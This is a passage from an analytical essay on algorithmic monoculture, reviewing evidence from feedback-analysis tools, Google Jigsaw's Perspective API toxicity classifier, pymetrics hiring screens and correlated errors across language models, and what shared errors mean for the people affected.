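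Human readers also have blind spots. *LLM-based Models for Detecting Emerging Topics in Service Feedback* (2026) compared labels from staff at a tax service with those from a language model called Zephyr. Staff put a large share of the feedback under "timeliness", while the model spread it over more topics. The researchers suggest that the staff's labels may reflect the service's emphasis on resolving concerns within a set time. If so, the model could help the service notice problems that staff overlook because of its time targets. But labelling errors could also produce a wider spread of topics, so the spread alone isn't evidence of accuracy.

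The tools are also useful to managers who have little time. Workday (2024) promotes Peakon's summaries as a way for them to see concerns about workload or burnout before they become serious, and lets them request a summary for a particular department or location. A manager with 800 comments and one afternoon might otherwise read only the first fifty. The summary is likely to be better than that, even if it omits details such as a warehouse worker's joke.

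### Employees who fear exposure and customers who can leave

Employees depend on the organization that reads their comments and may worry that a manager will recognize them. Under the privacy rules in Workday's *Concept*, an employer can ask Workday who wrote a Peakon comment. Workday says this is for cases such as threats of self-harm or signs of fraud, and recommends first inviting the employee to a conversation through the platform. But the employer makes the decision. An employee who knows this may hint at a problem or joke about it instead of complaining outright, which would make the comment harder for software to classify.

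To protect anonymity, platforms withhold results when too few people have commented. Copilot in Viva Glint reports up to ten topics and excludes any with fewer commenters than the employer's confidentiality threshold. Peakon needs at least ten comments to write a summary. It also needs enough comments with similar meanings to form topics, and Workday's *Setup Considerations AI Topics* warns that it may form none.

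These rules hide rare concerns along with the people who raise them. Suppose three of a warehouse's 200 workers write that late changes to the rota make it impossible to arrange care for a parent. If the threshold is five, their manager won't see the topic, however accurately the model reads the comments. Lowering the threshold could expose the three workers. Combining comments from several sites would be safer, since three workers at each of ten warehouses would make thirty.

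Very large employers face a further limit, because Copilot in Viva Glint uses a sample of at most 8,000 comments. The sample preserves the proportions of topics in the full set, but not those of demographic groups. If staff left 40,000 comments and 30 came from night cleaners, the sample would include about six of theirs on average. Most employers receive far fewer than 8,000 comments, so this wouldn't affect them.

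Customers usually have less to fear from being identified, and most can take their business elsewhere. A retailer that keeps sending the wrong size will eventually lose sales and realize that something is wrong, even if its software doesn't detect the problem. Leaving is less effective when competitors' software misses the same problem. If every shoe retailer's tool records the Scottish customer as "neutral", none of them learns that people like her are giving up, and she may get no better treatment at the next shop. Some customers can't leave at all, including the taxpayers whose feedback Zephyr sorted.

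An employee can leave too, but leaving is usually much harder for her, and her next employer may rent the same platform. For people who stay, as with the twenty canteens, a blind spot shared with other employers does little direct harm. But they might eventually benefit if other employers noticed that short notice of shifts was driving people away and competed for staff by publishing their rotas earlier.

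### What standard surveys had already made uniform

Organizations were asking the same questions long before they shared language models. In 2003, the consultant Fred Reichheld introduced the Net Promoter Score, which is based on asking customers how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a company. People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and the rest are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. A company with 50% promoters and 20% detractors scores 30, as does one with 30% promoters and no detractors, even though only the first has many unhappy customers.

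Standard engagement surveys have a similar effect on employers. Gallup compares a team's results with benchmarks from its database, which only works if organizations ask the same questions. Sentiment scores became a standard measure too. Potteiger cites research by Puschmann and Powell (2018) on how companies came to treat these scores as measuring what consumers prefer, although nobody had shown that they did.

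A shared model affects how organizations read the answers as well as what they ask. A survey may ask everyone about pay, managers and equipment, but an open comment box lets a worker write about caring for her mother. When people at each organization read those comments, they can disagree about what matters. If the organizations all use the same software with the same instructions, their readings could become as uniform as the questions.

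It is also harder to see what a model leaves out. Anyone can see from the Net Promoter formula that it ignores passives, and the formula stays the same from year to year. An employer can't inspect a vendor's model this way, and the vendor may replace it between surveys.

Uniformity has some advantages, as it did with the older surveys. If two employers' comments go through the same model, a difference between them is less likely to be due to the software. An employer could learn that its warehouse staff complain about short notice twice as often as staff elsewhere, which it couldn't tell from its own survey. The comparison would still be misleading if staff at one employer wrote in a dialect the model read badly.

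Peakon combines the old standard with the new one by summarizing comments separately for each Net Promoter band. This can help an unhappy minority. If 200 employees comment and only 12 are detractors, those 12 still get a summary of up to three short paragraphs, the same maximum as the other groups. A group with fewer than ten comments gets no summary. The bands are less helpful to someone who is content overall but has a serious warning. If a worker scores her workplace 9 and adds that the fire exit is blocked, the software groups her comment with those of the other promoters, and the summary may leave out her warning in favor of their praise.

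## Perspective API: one comment classifier used by many publishers

Perspective API is a free service for scoring online comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in February 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. It has a longer record than the AI features of feedback platforms, which are too new to show what happens when many organizations rely on one model for years. Through the API, a connection between programs, a newspaper's website could send Jigsaw each new comment and get back a toxicity score in about a tenth of a second.

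Perspective helps publishers decide whether other readers see a comment, but it doesn't identify what the comment argues. Its errors therefore come at an earlier stage than those of a tool that sorts comments into themes.

Several large publishers, including The New York Times and Vox Media, built Perspective API into their comment sections, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. *Toxic Bias* (2023) also lists Reddit, the Spanish newspaper El País and the gaming platform Faceit as users. By February 2021, the service was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective, including 50 that used it to measure online discussion and 61 that used it to test language models.

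### What the score means

According to Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it shows rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. Perspective gives each comment a score from 0 to 1. According to Jigsaw documentation quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 meant that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. The score therefore estimates the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, not how severe it is.

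Hartmann and colleagues dispute even that reading. They point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a test set in which half the comments were toxic, far more than on a normal website. If a score of 0.8 is accurate for such a set, a comment with that score has 4 to 1 odds of being toxic. But only 8% of comments were toxic in a collection of 1.8 million real comments that Jigsaw later published. The odds there would be 4 × 0.08/0.92, or about 0.35 to 1, so a comment with the same score would have a 26% chance of being toxic.

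The model learned from comments that people had rated. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early Jigsaw model trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version trained on 38 million records. Jigsaw drew these from comments that customers had sent to the service, unless a customer had opted out of storage, so publishers supplied much of the training text for the model they shared.

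### Comments that only mention an identity

Early versions gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had tested the model and audited the raters' labels without noticing the problem, and users found it. When Fortune (2017) reported on the complaints that September, Jigsaw replied that Perspective was an early-stage technology that would "naturally improve over time".

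The raters had mostly labelled the comments correctly, but people online often use the word "gay" as an insult. Dixon and colleagues found it in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test sample, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096/0.005). The model had seen too few harmless uses to learn that the word itself was neutral.

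They fixed this by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. Jigsaw used the same technique in Perspective, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compared the first version with the sixth. The paper measured how often a harmless sentence containing an identity term correctly scored lower than a toxic sentence without it. The rate rose from 43% to 91% for "homosexual", from 57% to 84% for "gay" and from 67% to 98% for "lesbian".

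Those sentences were short and artificial. When Borkan and colleagues tested real comments, the repair had clearly helped with those under 100 characters but made much less difference across comments of all lengths. It mainly helped the groups whose problem someone had already noticed. Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for Black and Asian people, and the scores for short comments about them didn't improve.

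These results are now out of date. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites later English tests in which Perspective scored between 0.96 and 1.0 for every identity term on a measure of how well it separated toxic from harmless sentences, where 1 is perfect. But the testers had made these sentences by swapping one identity term for another, and Borkan and colleagues had found more bias in real comments than in sentences of that kind.

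### African American English

Perspective also scored some comments wrongly because of their dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, compared phrases in African American English with equivalents in general American English. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand the second as harmless.

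They then scored several collections of tweets with Perspective and used other software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect. In two collections that researchers had assembled to study abusive language, this estimate correlated with Perspective's toxicity score at 0.31 and 0.45. In random tweets from a broader collection the correlation was only 0.06, so dialect accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in scores. Even with a correlation this small, individual comments can have very large errors, such as the one that scored 95%. The correlations are evidence of bias only if tweets in the dialect are no more toxic than others on average, which Sap and colleagues assume. Their headline result, that such tweets were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive, comes from classifiers they trained, not from Perspective.

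They also ran an experiment that suggests where the error came from. Crowd workers judged whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average was 0.55 when workers saw only the tweet and 0.44 when they also saw a note about its dialect. If Jigsaw's raters also overestimated how offensive the dialect was, adding harmless examples would not be enough to fix the bias, because the existing labels would still be wrong. A Jigsaw representative told Fortune (2019) that context "really matters" in structuring its data, but did not say where its raters came from. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never published details about its raters, so outsiders could measure the bias but not trace its cause.

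### One score on many websites

If twenty websites send Perspective the same comment, they all get the same score. Each site then holds the comment back, or takes some other action, if the score is above that site's threshold. The comment software described in Coral's *Toxic Comments* gave news sites a default threshold of 0.8. The table applies three thresholds to harmless sentences. The first two sentences come from Jigsaw slides on the Data Council website, which illustrate a model before any repair, and the third is from Sap and colleagues.

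| Sentence | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation." | 0.52 | held | published | published |
| "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." | 0.82 | held | held | published |
| "I saw his ass yesterday." | 0.95 | held | held | held |

Different thresholds therefore reduce the effect of a shared error, but they do not make the sites' decisions independent. If a harmless comment scores high enough to be held at a site with a threshold of 0.9, it is also held at every site with a lower threshold. With separate classifiers, a comment held on one site might pass on another. Raising the threshold also lets more abuse through.

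On Coral's software, a commenter whose draft scored above the threshold got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, a moderator decided whether to publish it. Conversation AI, Jigsaw's research project, advised against fully automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". But Coral's moderators saw the score, so they may have tended to follow it, as reviewers seem to do with Consult's labels. The New York Times ran its own test of how Perspective treated identity terms and told its moderators the results.

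The same bias could have opposite effects on different sites. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores every comment containing "gay" too highly. A site that deletes high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss gay people's lives. If moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word may appear sooner than others. On a site that publishes reviewed comments in batches, the bias may not affect commenters.

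Moderators are less likely to catch abuse that scores too low, because they may never see it. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* reports that "Your comment is stupid and wrong" scored 93%, but only 24% after the testers replaced one letter with a lookalike character. Anyone who found this trick could have used it on every site that relied on Perspective. Lees and colleagues report that their 2022 model was better at reading disguised words.

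### When Jigsaw changed the model

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which changed the scores its customers received. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring a well-known collection of about 100,000 text snippets from the web. Other researchers had split each snippet into an opening and a continuation, and had scored the collection with Perspective in 2020. In that first scoring, 21,744 openings scored above 0.5 and so counted as toxic. In February 2023, 11,676 of the same openings did.

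Many of the changes were improvements. "Are you developing an IoT product", a question about internet-connected devices, had scored 0.78 and now scored 0.02. Semen Padang, the name of an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01. The collection originally had 25,000 full snippets that scored 0.75 or more, but only 5,228 did after rescoring. A website with that threshold would have held back far fewer of these texts, and an editor who didn't know about the update might have concluded that readers had become more polite. Ordinary comments may have changed less, since the collection was deliberately built to include many high-scoring texts.

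The update also affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models. Its organizers had scored the models' output for toxicity at different times and compared the results as if the scoring had stayed the same. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output from all 37 models in April 2023, 13 results and 24 rankings changed. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcing changes but said it couldn't notify users of every update. Customers also couldn't go back to an earlier version. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advised researchers to rescore old text whenever they compared it with new text. Rescoring will be impossible once the service closes.

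### The closure

Jigsaw's undated *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* told users they could request access or a larger quota until February 2026. The service remains active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw gives two reasons for closing it: AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's own mission has changed. It offers no direct help with migration but notes that various tools inspired by Perspective are available.

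Every remaining customer therefore has to replace the tool by the same date. A publisher can't simply keep its threshold of 0.8, because another classifier may give the same comments very different scores. It will need to test the new tool on its own comments, and any long-running record of toxicity on its site will have a break where the tool changed.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed some alternatives to Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so switching to it may not remove Perspective's biases. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the company can change the underlying model without changing the service's name, as Jigsaw did. Publishers will again depend on one company if most of them choose OpenAI's service. Choosing different tools may reduce the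 overlap in errors, but outsiders will then have more tools to check.

To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. They also asked Jigsaw to publish the models and the instructions it gave its raters. Handing over a shared tool has a precedent. In 2022, Meta transferred its testing platform Dynabench to the non-profit MLCommons.

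Some of Perspective's errors may outlast it in language models trained on data it filtered. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports that Google and DeepMind used it to remove toxic text from training data. If it removed too much African American English, the resulting models had fewer examples of the dialect to learn from. Testing those models with Perspective wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it would have made the same mistakes when scoring their output as when filtering their training data.

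### Did sharing make the errors easier to find and repair?

Perspective is probably the best real example of the advantage that Hedden and Raghavan attribute to a single algorithm. AlgorithmWatch could test 198 phrases in three languages without help from any publisher, and its results were relevant to all of them. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, compared with 3% for the same sentence about a French man. A sentence by a gay man scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French, so German publishers had more reason to worry than French ones. Other researchers found that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention.

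When Jigsaw improved the model, its customers got the improvement without having to install it. If publishers had built their own tools from similar comments and ratings, those tools could well have had the same bias against African American English. Classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained on other data also penalized the dialect.

However, much of this advantage came from Perspective's openness. Jigsaw let outsiders query the model, published research on its failures and, according to Jigsaw's *Research*, based a public competition on about 2 million comments. An equally widely shared tool available only to paying customers would be much harder to investigate. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because of this openness, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

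Finding an error also didn't guarantee a prompt or complete repair. The company that runs a shared tool can fix an error for everyone who uses it, but they have to wait for the company to do so. ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* criticizes Jigsaw's first response, which included labelling low-scoring text "not toxic", and complains that users got only a generic warning about mistakes. Researchers continued to document the dialect problem after 2019.

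### Why a language model is harder to check

Perspective had one main task and one definition of toxicity. Some news sites could work with Jigsaw on a version trained on their own past comments, but all customers of the standard service got the same score for the same text. Anyone who found a strange result could report the sentence and the score, and others could repeat the test until Jigsaw changed the model.

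A general-purpose language model takes instructions from each user, so one newspaper can tell it to allow swearing and another can explain that a phrase is harmless in African American English. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two models built for moderation, also accept a written policy. This should make errors less uniform across organizations than they were with Perspective, and it lets a publisher try to correct a problem without waiting for the developer. But Hartmann and colleagues warn that whoever writes the instructions then chooses the definition, and that people track changes to those instructions no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model.

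The flexibility also makes outside testing less informative. If a researcher shows that GPT-4o misreads a dialect under one set of instructions, a vendor can reply that its product uses different ones. To settle this, the researcher would need the vendor's instructions, the exact model version and the steps that process its output. The UK's Consult comes fairly close to allowing this because its code and prompts are public, but commercial feedback platforms generally don't publish theirs.

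## One hiring vendor across 156 employers

In hiring, researchers have measured what happens to the same people when many real organizations use one company's tool. The company, pymetrics, screens job applicants with online games, and its records track applicants across employers. The studies of Perspective API tested sentences and didn't track commenters across websites. Because hiring software selects people instead of interpreting opinions, the pymetrics evidence can't show how well a language model reads comments.

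### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers can end up hiring worse people if they all switch to the same tool, even if the tool is more accurate than what they used before. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can get its list from its own evaluator, who works independently of the other firm's, or from an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

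Suppose two of three candidates are equally strong and the third is weak. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm is more accurate, and ranks her second 55% of the time, last 45% and never first. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
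|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 26% | 30% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 11% | 27.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 27.5% chance of hiring the weak candidate, compared with 26% if both had kept their own evaluators. The harm falls on the firm that hires second. It has to take the second name on the list its rival used, and 55% of the time that is the weak candidate. If both firms used their own evaluators, the second firm would evaluate the remaining candidates itself, and its risk would be 32%.

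The effect can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, sharing the algorithm lowers the total quality of the people hired by about 4%. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing their own sources of advice achieve at least half the total quality of the best possible arrangement. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that rankings tend to put any two candidates in the right order.

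### A measure of how often everyone fails the same person

Kleinberg and Raghavan were concerned with employers, who hire worse people. Applicants have a different worry, which is outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get the same bad result from every organization they deal with. In their 2022 paper, *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a ratio to measure it:

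homogenization = share of people whom all k organizations fail / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the share of people the first organization fails, f₂ the share the second fails, and so on. Multiplying them gives the share that all the organizations would fail if they decided independently, so a ratio of 1 means the failures coincide as often as they would by chance. If three employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, all three will reject 6.4% of applicants. If all three actually reject 12.8%, the ratio is 2. If they make identical decisions, all three reject the same 40%, and the ratio is 6.25.

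Dividing by the expected rate lets us compare accurate systems with inaccurate ones, but a high ratio can describe a very rare event. If ten employers each reject 40% of applicants and their decisions are independent, about 1 person in 10,000 will be turned down by all ten. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the ratio would be about 10, but few people would be affected.

### What pymetrics does with an applicant

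Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022 for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. More than half of these employers have annual revenues of at least $5 billion.

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model by comparing how at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role played with how random people from its database played. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models don't recommend 41.8% of applicants.

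The researchers treat these applicants as rejected, because a typical position attracts about 2,400 applications and few employers would review them all by hand. They don't know what the employers did with the recommendations.

Models trained for different employers still have a lot in common. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. If she plays badly once, those results are used for every pymetrics client she applies to during that time.

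The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, writes that applicants to two pymetrics clients get the same score twice, but that happens only when both clients use the same model. Very few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so the shared models explain little of the overall pattern. Harver, which owns pymetrics, didn't respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

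### How often every position rejected the same applicant

Systemic rejection means being turned down by every organization a person applies to. About 84% of the people in the records applied only once, so the evidence comes from the rest. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and systemic rejection exceeded that baseline for every number of applications.

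Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected half its applicants, the expected number would be less than one.

These figures may exaggerate the effect of sharing a vendor. People who get a job usually stop applying, so those who apply ten times could include unusually many people whom the models had already rejected several times.

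To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a simulation. They had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs, and got results for 939 applicants. To keep the simulation realistic, they matched each person only with models for jobs that similar applicants had sought, about 145 models per person. They drew models at random from each person's set and calculated the share of people whom none of the drawn models recommended. That share fell below 0.1% only when each person had 25 simulated applications. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

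### Whether the vendor is the cause

Employers may also reject the same applicant because she is a poor fit for all of their jobs. The researchers have no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't separate this explanation from the effect of the shared tool. They say this missing measure affects their finding about systemic rejection but not their findings about race.

This is the hiring version of the problem that Jo and colleagues found with hard questions. To correct for it, researchers would need outside evidence, such as how well people performed in jobs they got by other routes. If researchers instead treated anyone whom most pymetrics models reject as a weak candidate, any flaw the models share would stay hidden, because the people it wrongly rejects would be counted as weak candidates.

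For comparison, the researchers used an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Those companies used a mixture of human judgment and software, probably from different vendors. Their decisions closely matched what would be expected if each company had decided independently.

| Applications per fictional person | Rejected by all, if independent | Rejected by all, observed |
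|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The experiment's design probably accounts for some of the difference, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that systemic rejection comes from sharing a vendor. The experimenters made the applications about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for all the companies to reject. They also rarely sent the same résumé twice. To get repeat applicants, Bommasani and colleagues had to count two résumés as the same person if they matched on name, race, gender and a few other traits, even if the rest differed. Even if all 108 companies had used one algorithm, it might have given different results to résumés counted as the same person.

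Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that "there is no causal evidence in our paper". The study shows that one vendor's models reject the same people more often than independent decisions would. It does not show how much of this would remain if the employers used different vendors.

### How a pooled audit can miss discrimination

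US regulators check for adverse impact on a group by dividing the rate at which an employer selects that group by the rate for the group it selects most often. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. The researchers pooled all of pymetrics' recommendations and found that the models had recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes. An earlier analysis by pymetrics reached the same conclusion.

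But the rule applies to each job separately, and pooling jobs can hide large differences between them. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
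| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the test, one for adverse impact on white applicants and the other for adverse impact on Black applicants, yet the pooled figures for the two groups are equal. In the real data, only 4 positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so the pooled figures probably passed mainly because many positions with small gaps diluted the ones with large gaps.

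When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data (10.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the 26% as a share of applicants, but 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

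The 10.6% is corrected for the significant results that testing hundreds of positions will produce by chance. Without that correction it would be 17.6%. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, so the true number of positions with adverse impact could be higher.

Applicants never give their name or race in the games, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. Bana guesses that some ways of playing act as proxies for race. One game uses balloons to measure how much risk a player will take, and people who have lived in poverty may play it more cautiously than people who have always had money. The models also learn from each client's existing staff, who may not be very diverse.

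Audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which was passed in 2021 and regulates hiring algorithms directly, could miss all of these problems. The city's guidance describes a vendor giving an independent auditor historical data from several employers. Its worked example appears to merge the data before calculating the ratios, the method that made pymetrics' recommendations look acceptable. An employer could then buy the tool based on acceptable audit results without learning that the model for its own finance jobs fails the test.

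Testing each position separately solves this problem but doesn't reveal systemic rejection. An auditor could find that the screening for all ten positions a woman applied to was fair to every group and still not know that she was rejected for all ten. Someone has to link each applicant's results across employers to find that out.

### Reasons to think that sharing does applicants little harm

In the simulation, every one of the 939 applicants got a recommendation from at least one model, and even the person with the fewest got 52 of a possible 495. The models evidently differ a good deal. People apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, but someone who has had several rejections may do better by trying a different kind of work than by applying for more jobs like the ones that rejected them.

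A more basic objection is that a rejection by software isn't the same as a lost job. pymetrics recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, but the number of vacancies is fixed. If every client's model rejects the same applicant, the jobs still go to other people. Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with two firms and three candidates. One candidate goes without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate's chance of being that person is one in three either way (2 of the 6 possible shared rankings, or 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones).

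Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, find that applicants are better off on average when all firms use the same evaluation. In their model, anyone who passes the shared evaluation gets an offer from every firm and takes her favourite. With separate evaluations, the same number of people find jobs, but many have to accept a firm they like less. A shared evaluation also removes the advantage of people who can send many applications, because extra applications don't produce new evaluations.

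Employers do worse with a shared evaluation in this model, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's. When enough firms judge candidates separately, strong candidates almost always impress at least one firm, so nearly all the jobs go to the best people. If the firms share one evaluation, a strong candidate who is rated low by chance is rejected by all of them, and a weaker candidate gets the job. This keeps the average outcome for applicants high but doesn't help the candidate who was rejected.

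These results are a good reason not to treat the 4% as extra unemployment. They are less reassuring about race, because Peng and Garg acknowledge that their model doesn't address biases that a shared evaluation could spread to every firm.

### What the researchers recommend

Bommasani and colleagues make four recommendations, mainly for the United States. Regulators and auditors should measure adverse impact for each position instead of pooling the data. Agencies should look for systemic rejection in the labour market, either by surveying how long people search for work or by using their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records. They should also monitor how many employers depend on the same algorithms. Legislators should consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

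The recommendation about access may be the most urgent, because the study depended on pymetrics' willingness to share its data. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

### What carries over to listening

People carry their habits of expression from one organization to the next, much as they carry their pymetrics game results. If the Mill Road resident's council, employer and hospital all use the same language model, and it tends to leave out the worry at the end of a supportive comment, each could record her as satisfied.

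This would be harder to detect than it was in hiring, because pymetrics gave each applicant the same identifier across employers, whereas consultation software often removes names, and employees may need anonymity to speak freely. But the simulation suggests a method that doesn't require identifying anyone. Researchers could write a set of test comments, run them through many organizations' tools and count how many comments every tool misread. They would need the vendors' cooperation, as they did with pymetrics.

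If a vendor pools results from all its clients into one accuracy figure, that figure could also hide the fact that its tool works well on hotel reviews but badly on comments from hospital cleaners.

The reassuring theory about applicants depends on a fixed number of places, so it doesn't carry over to councils' summaries of opinion. Once a firm hires someone, the next firm has to choose somebody else, even if it uses the same ranking. Any number of councils can report the same theme, so they can all report the same five and leave out the sixth. However, a council can add a sixth theme to its summary far more easily than an employer can create a job. Councils also don't compete for themes, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's result about firms that hire second doesn't apply to them.

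The stakes for individuals are also usually lower than in hiring. A rejected applicant loses her chance of that job, and another person's application can't help her, but a resident whose comment is misread may still get what she wanted if a neighbour makes the same point more clearly. Misreading does the most harm when people who share a concern also express it in the same way, because the tool may then miss all of them.

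We can't estimate the size of the effect in opinion analysis from its size in hiring. pymetrics' models score how people play games, and each is trained on data from a particular client's staff. A language model interprets text, and thousands of organizations may use the same one with little or no retraining.

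## Whether models from different companies make different mistakes

A council can avoid depending on the same language model as everyone else by buying from a vendor that uses a different one. That helps only if models from different companies make different mistakes. On questions with right answers, they often make the same mistakes, though researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

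### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

The largest comparison of models' mistakes is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The researchers collected models' answers to two public sets of multiple-choice questions, one on the website Hugging Face and one in HELM, a benchmark from Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

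| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions offer ten answers instead of four.

Vendors' names don't reliably show which models make the same mistakes. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of these. The researchers know of no public link between the two models. Comparing the models' answers would have revealed almost none of these shared errors.

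On HELM, accuracy predicted shared mistakes better than company did. Two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added 2 percentage points, while the figure rose to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 points, slightly less than the 7 added by sharing a company.

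An organization looking for a second model will usually choose among the best ones, which tend to make similar mistakes. But better models also make fewer mistakes, so the number they share can fall even as the proportion they share rises. The models in this study are much less capable than today's, so its results can't show whether the number of shared mistakes has since risen or fallen.

The overlap also makes it risky to check one model's work with another. When the researchers used a strong model to grade weaker ones, it marked many wrong answers as correct because it would have given the same answers. It often overrated models from its own company the most. A similar problem could arise in opinion analysis. The UK Department for Transport, for example, used a language model to judge whether the themes its tool found matched those found by people.

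### Twenty firms with different models

The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, up to 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest.

| How the 20 firms choose | Applicants whom no firm interviews |
|---|---|
| All use one model | 75% |
| They use a variety of models | about 20% |
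| They choose independently at random | 0.3% |

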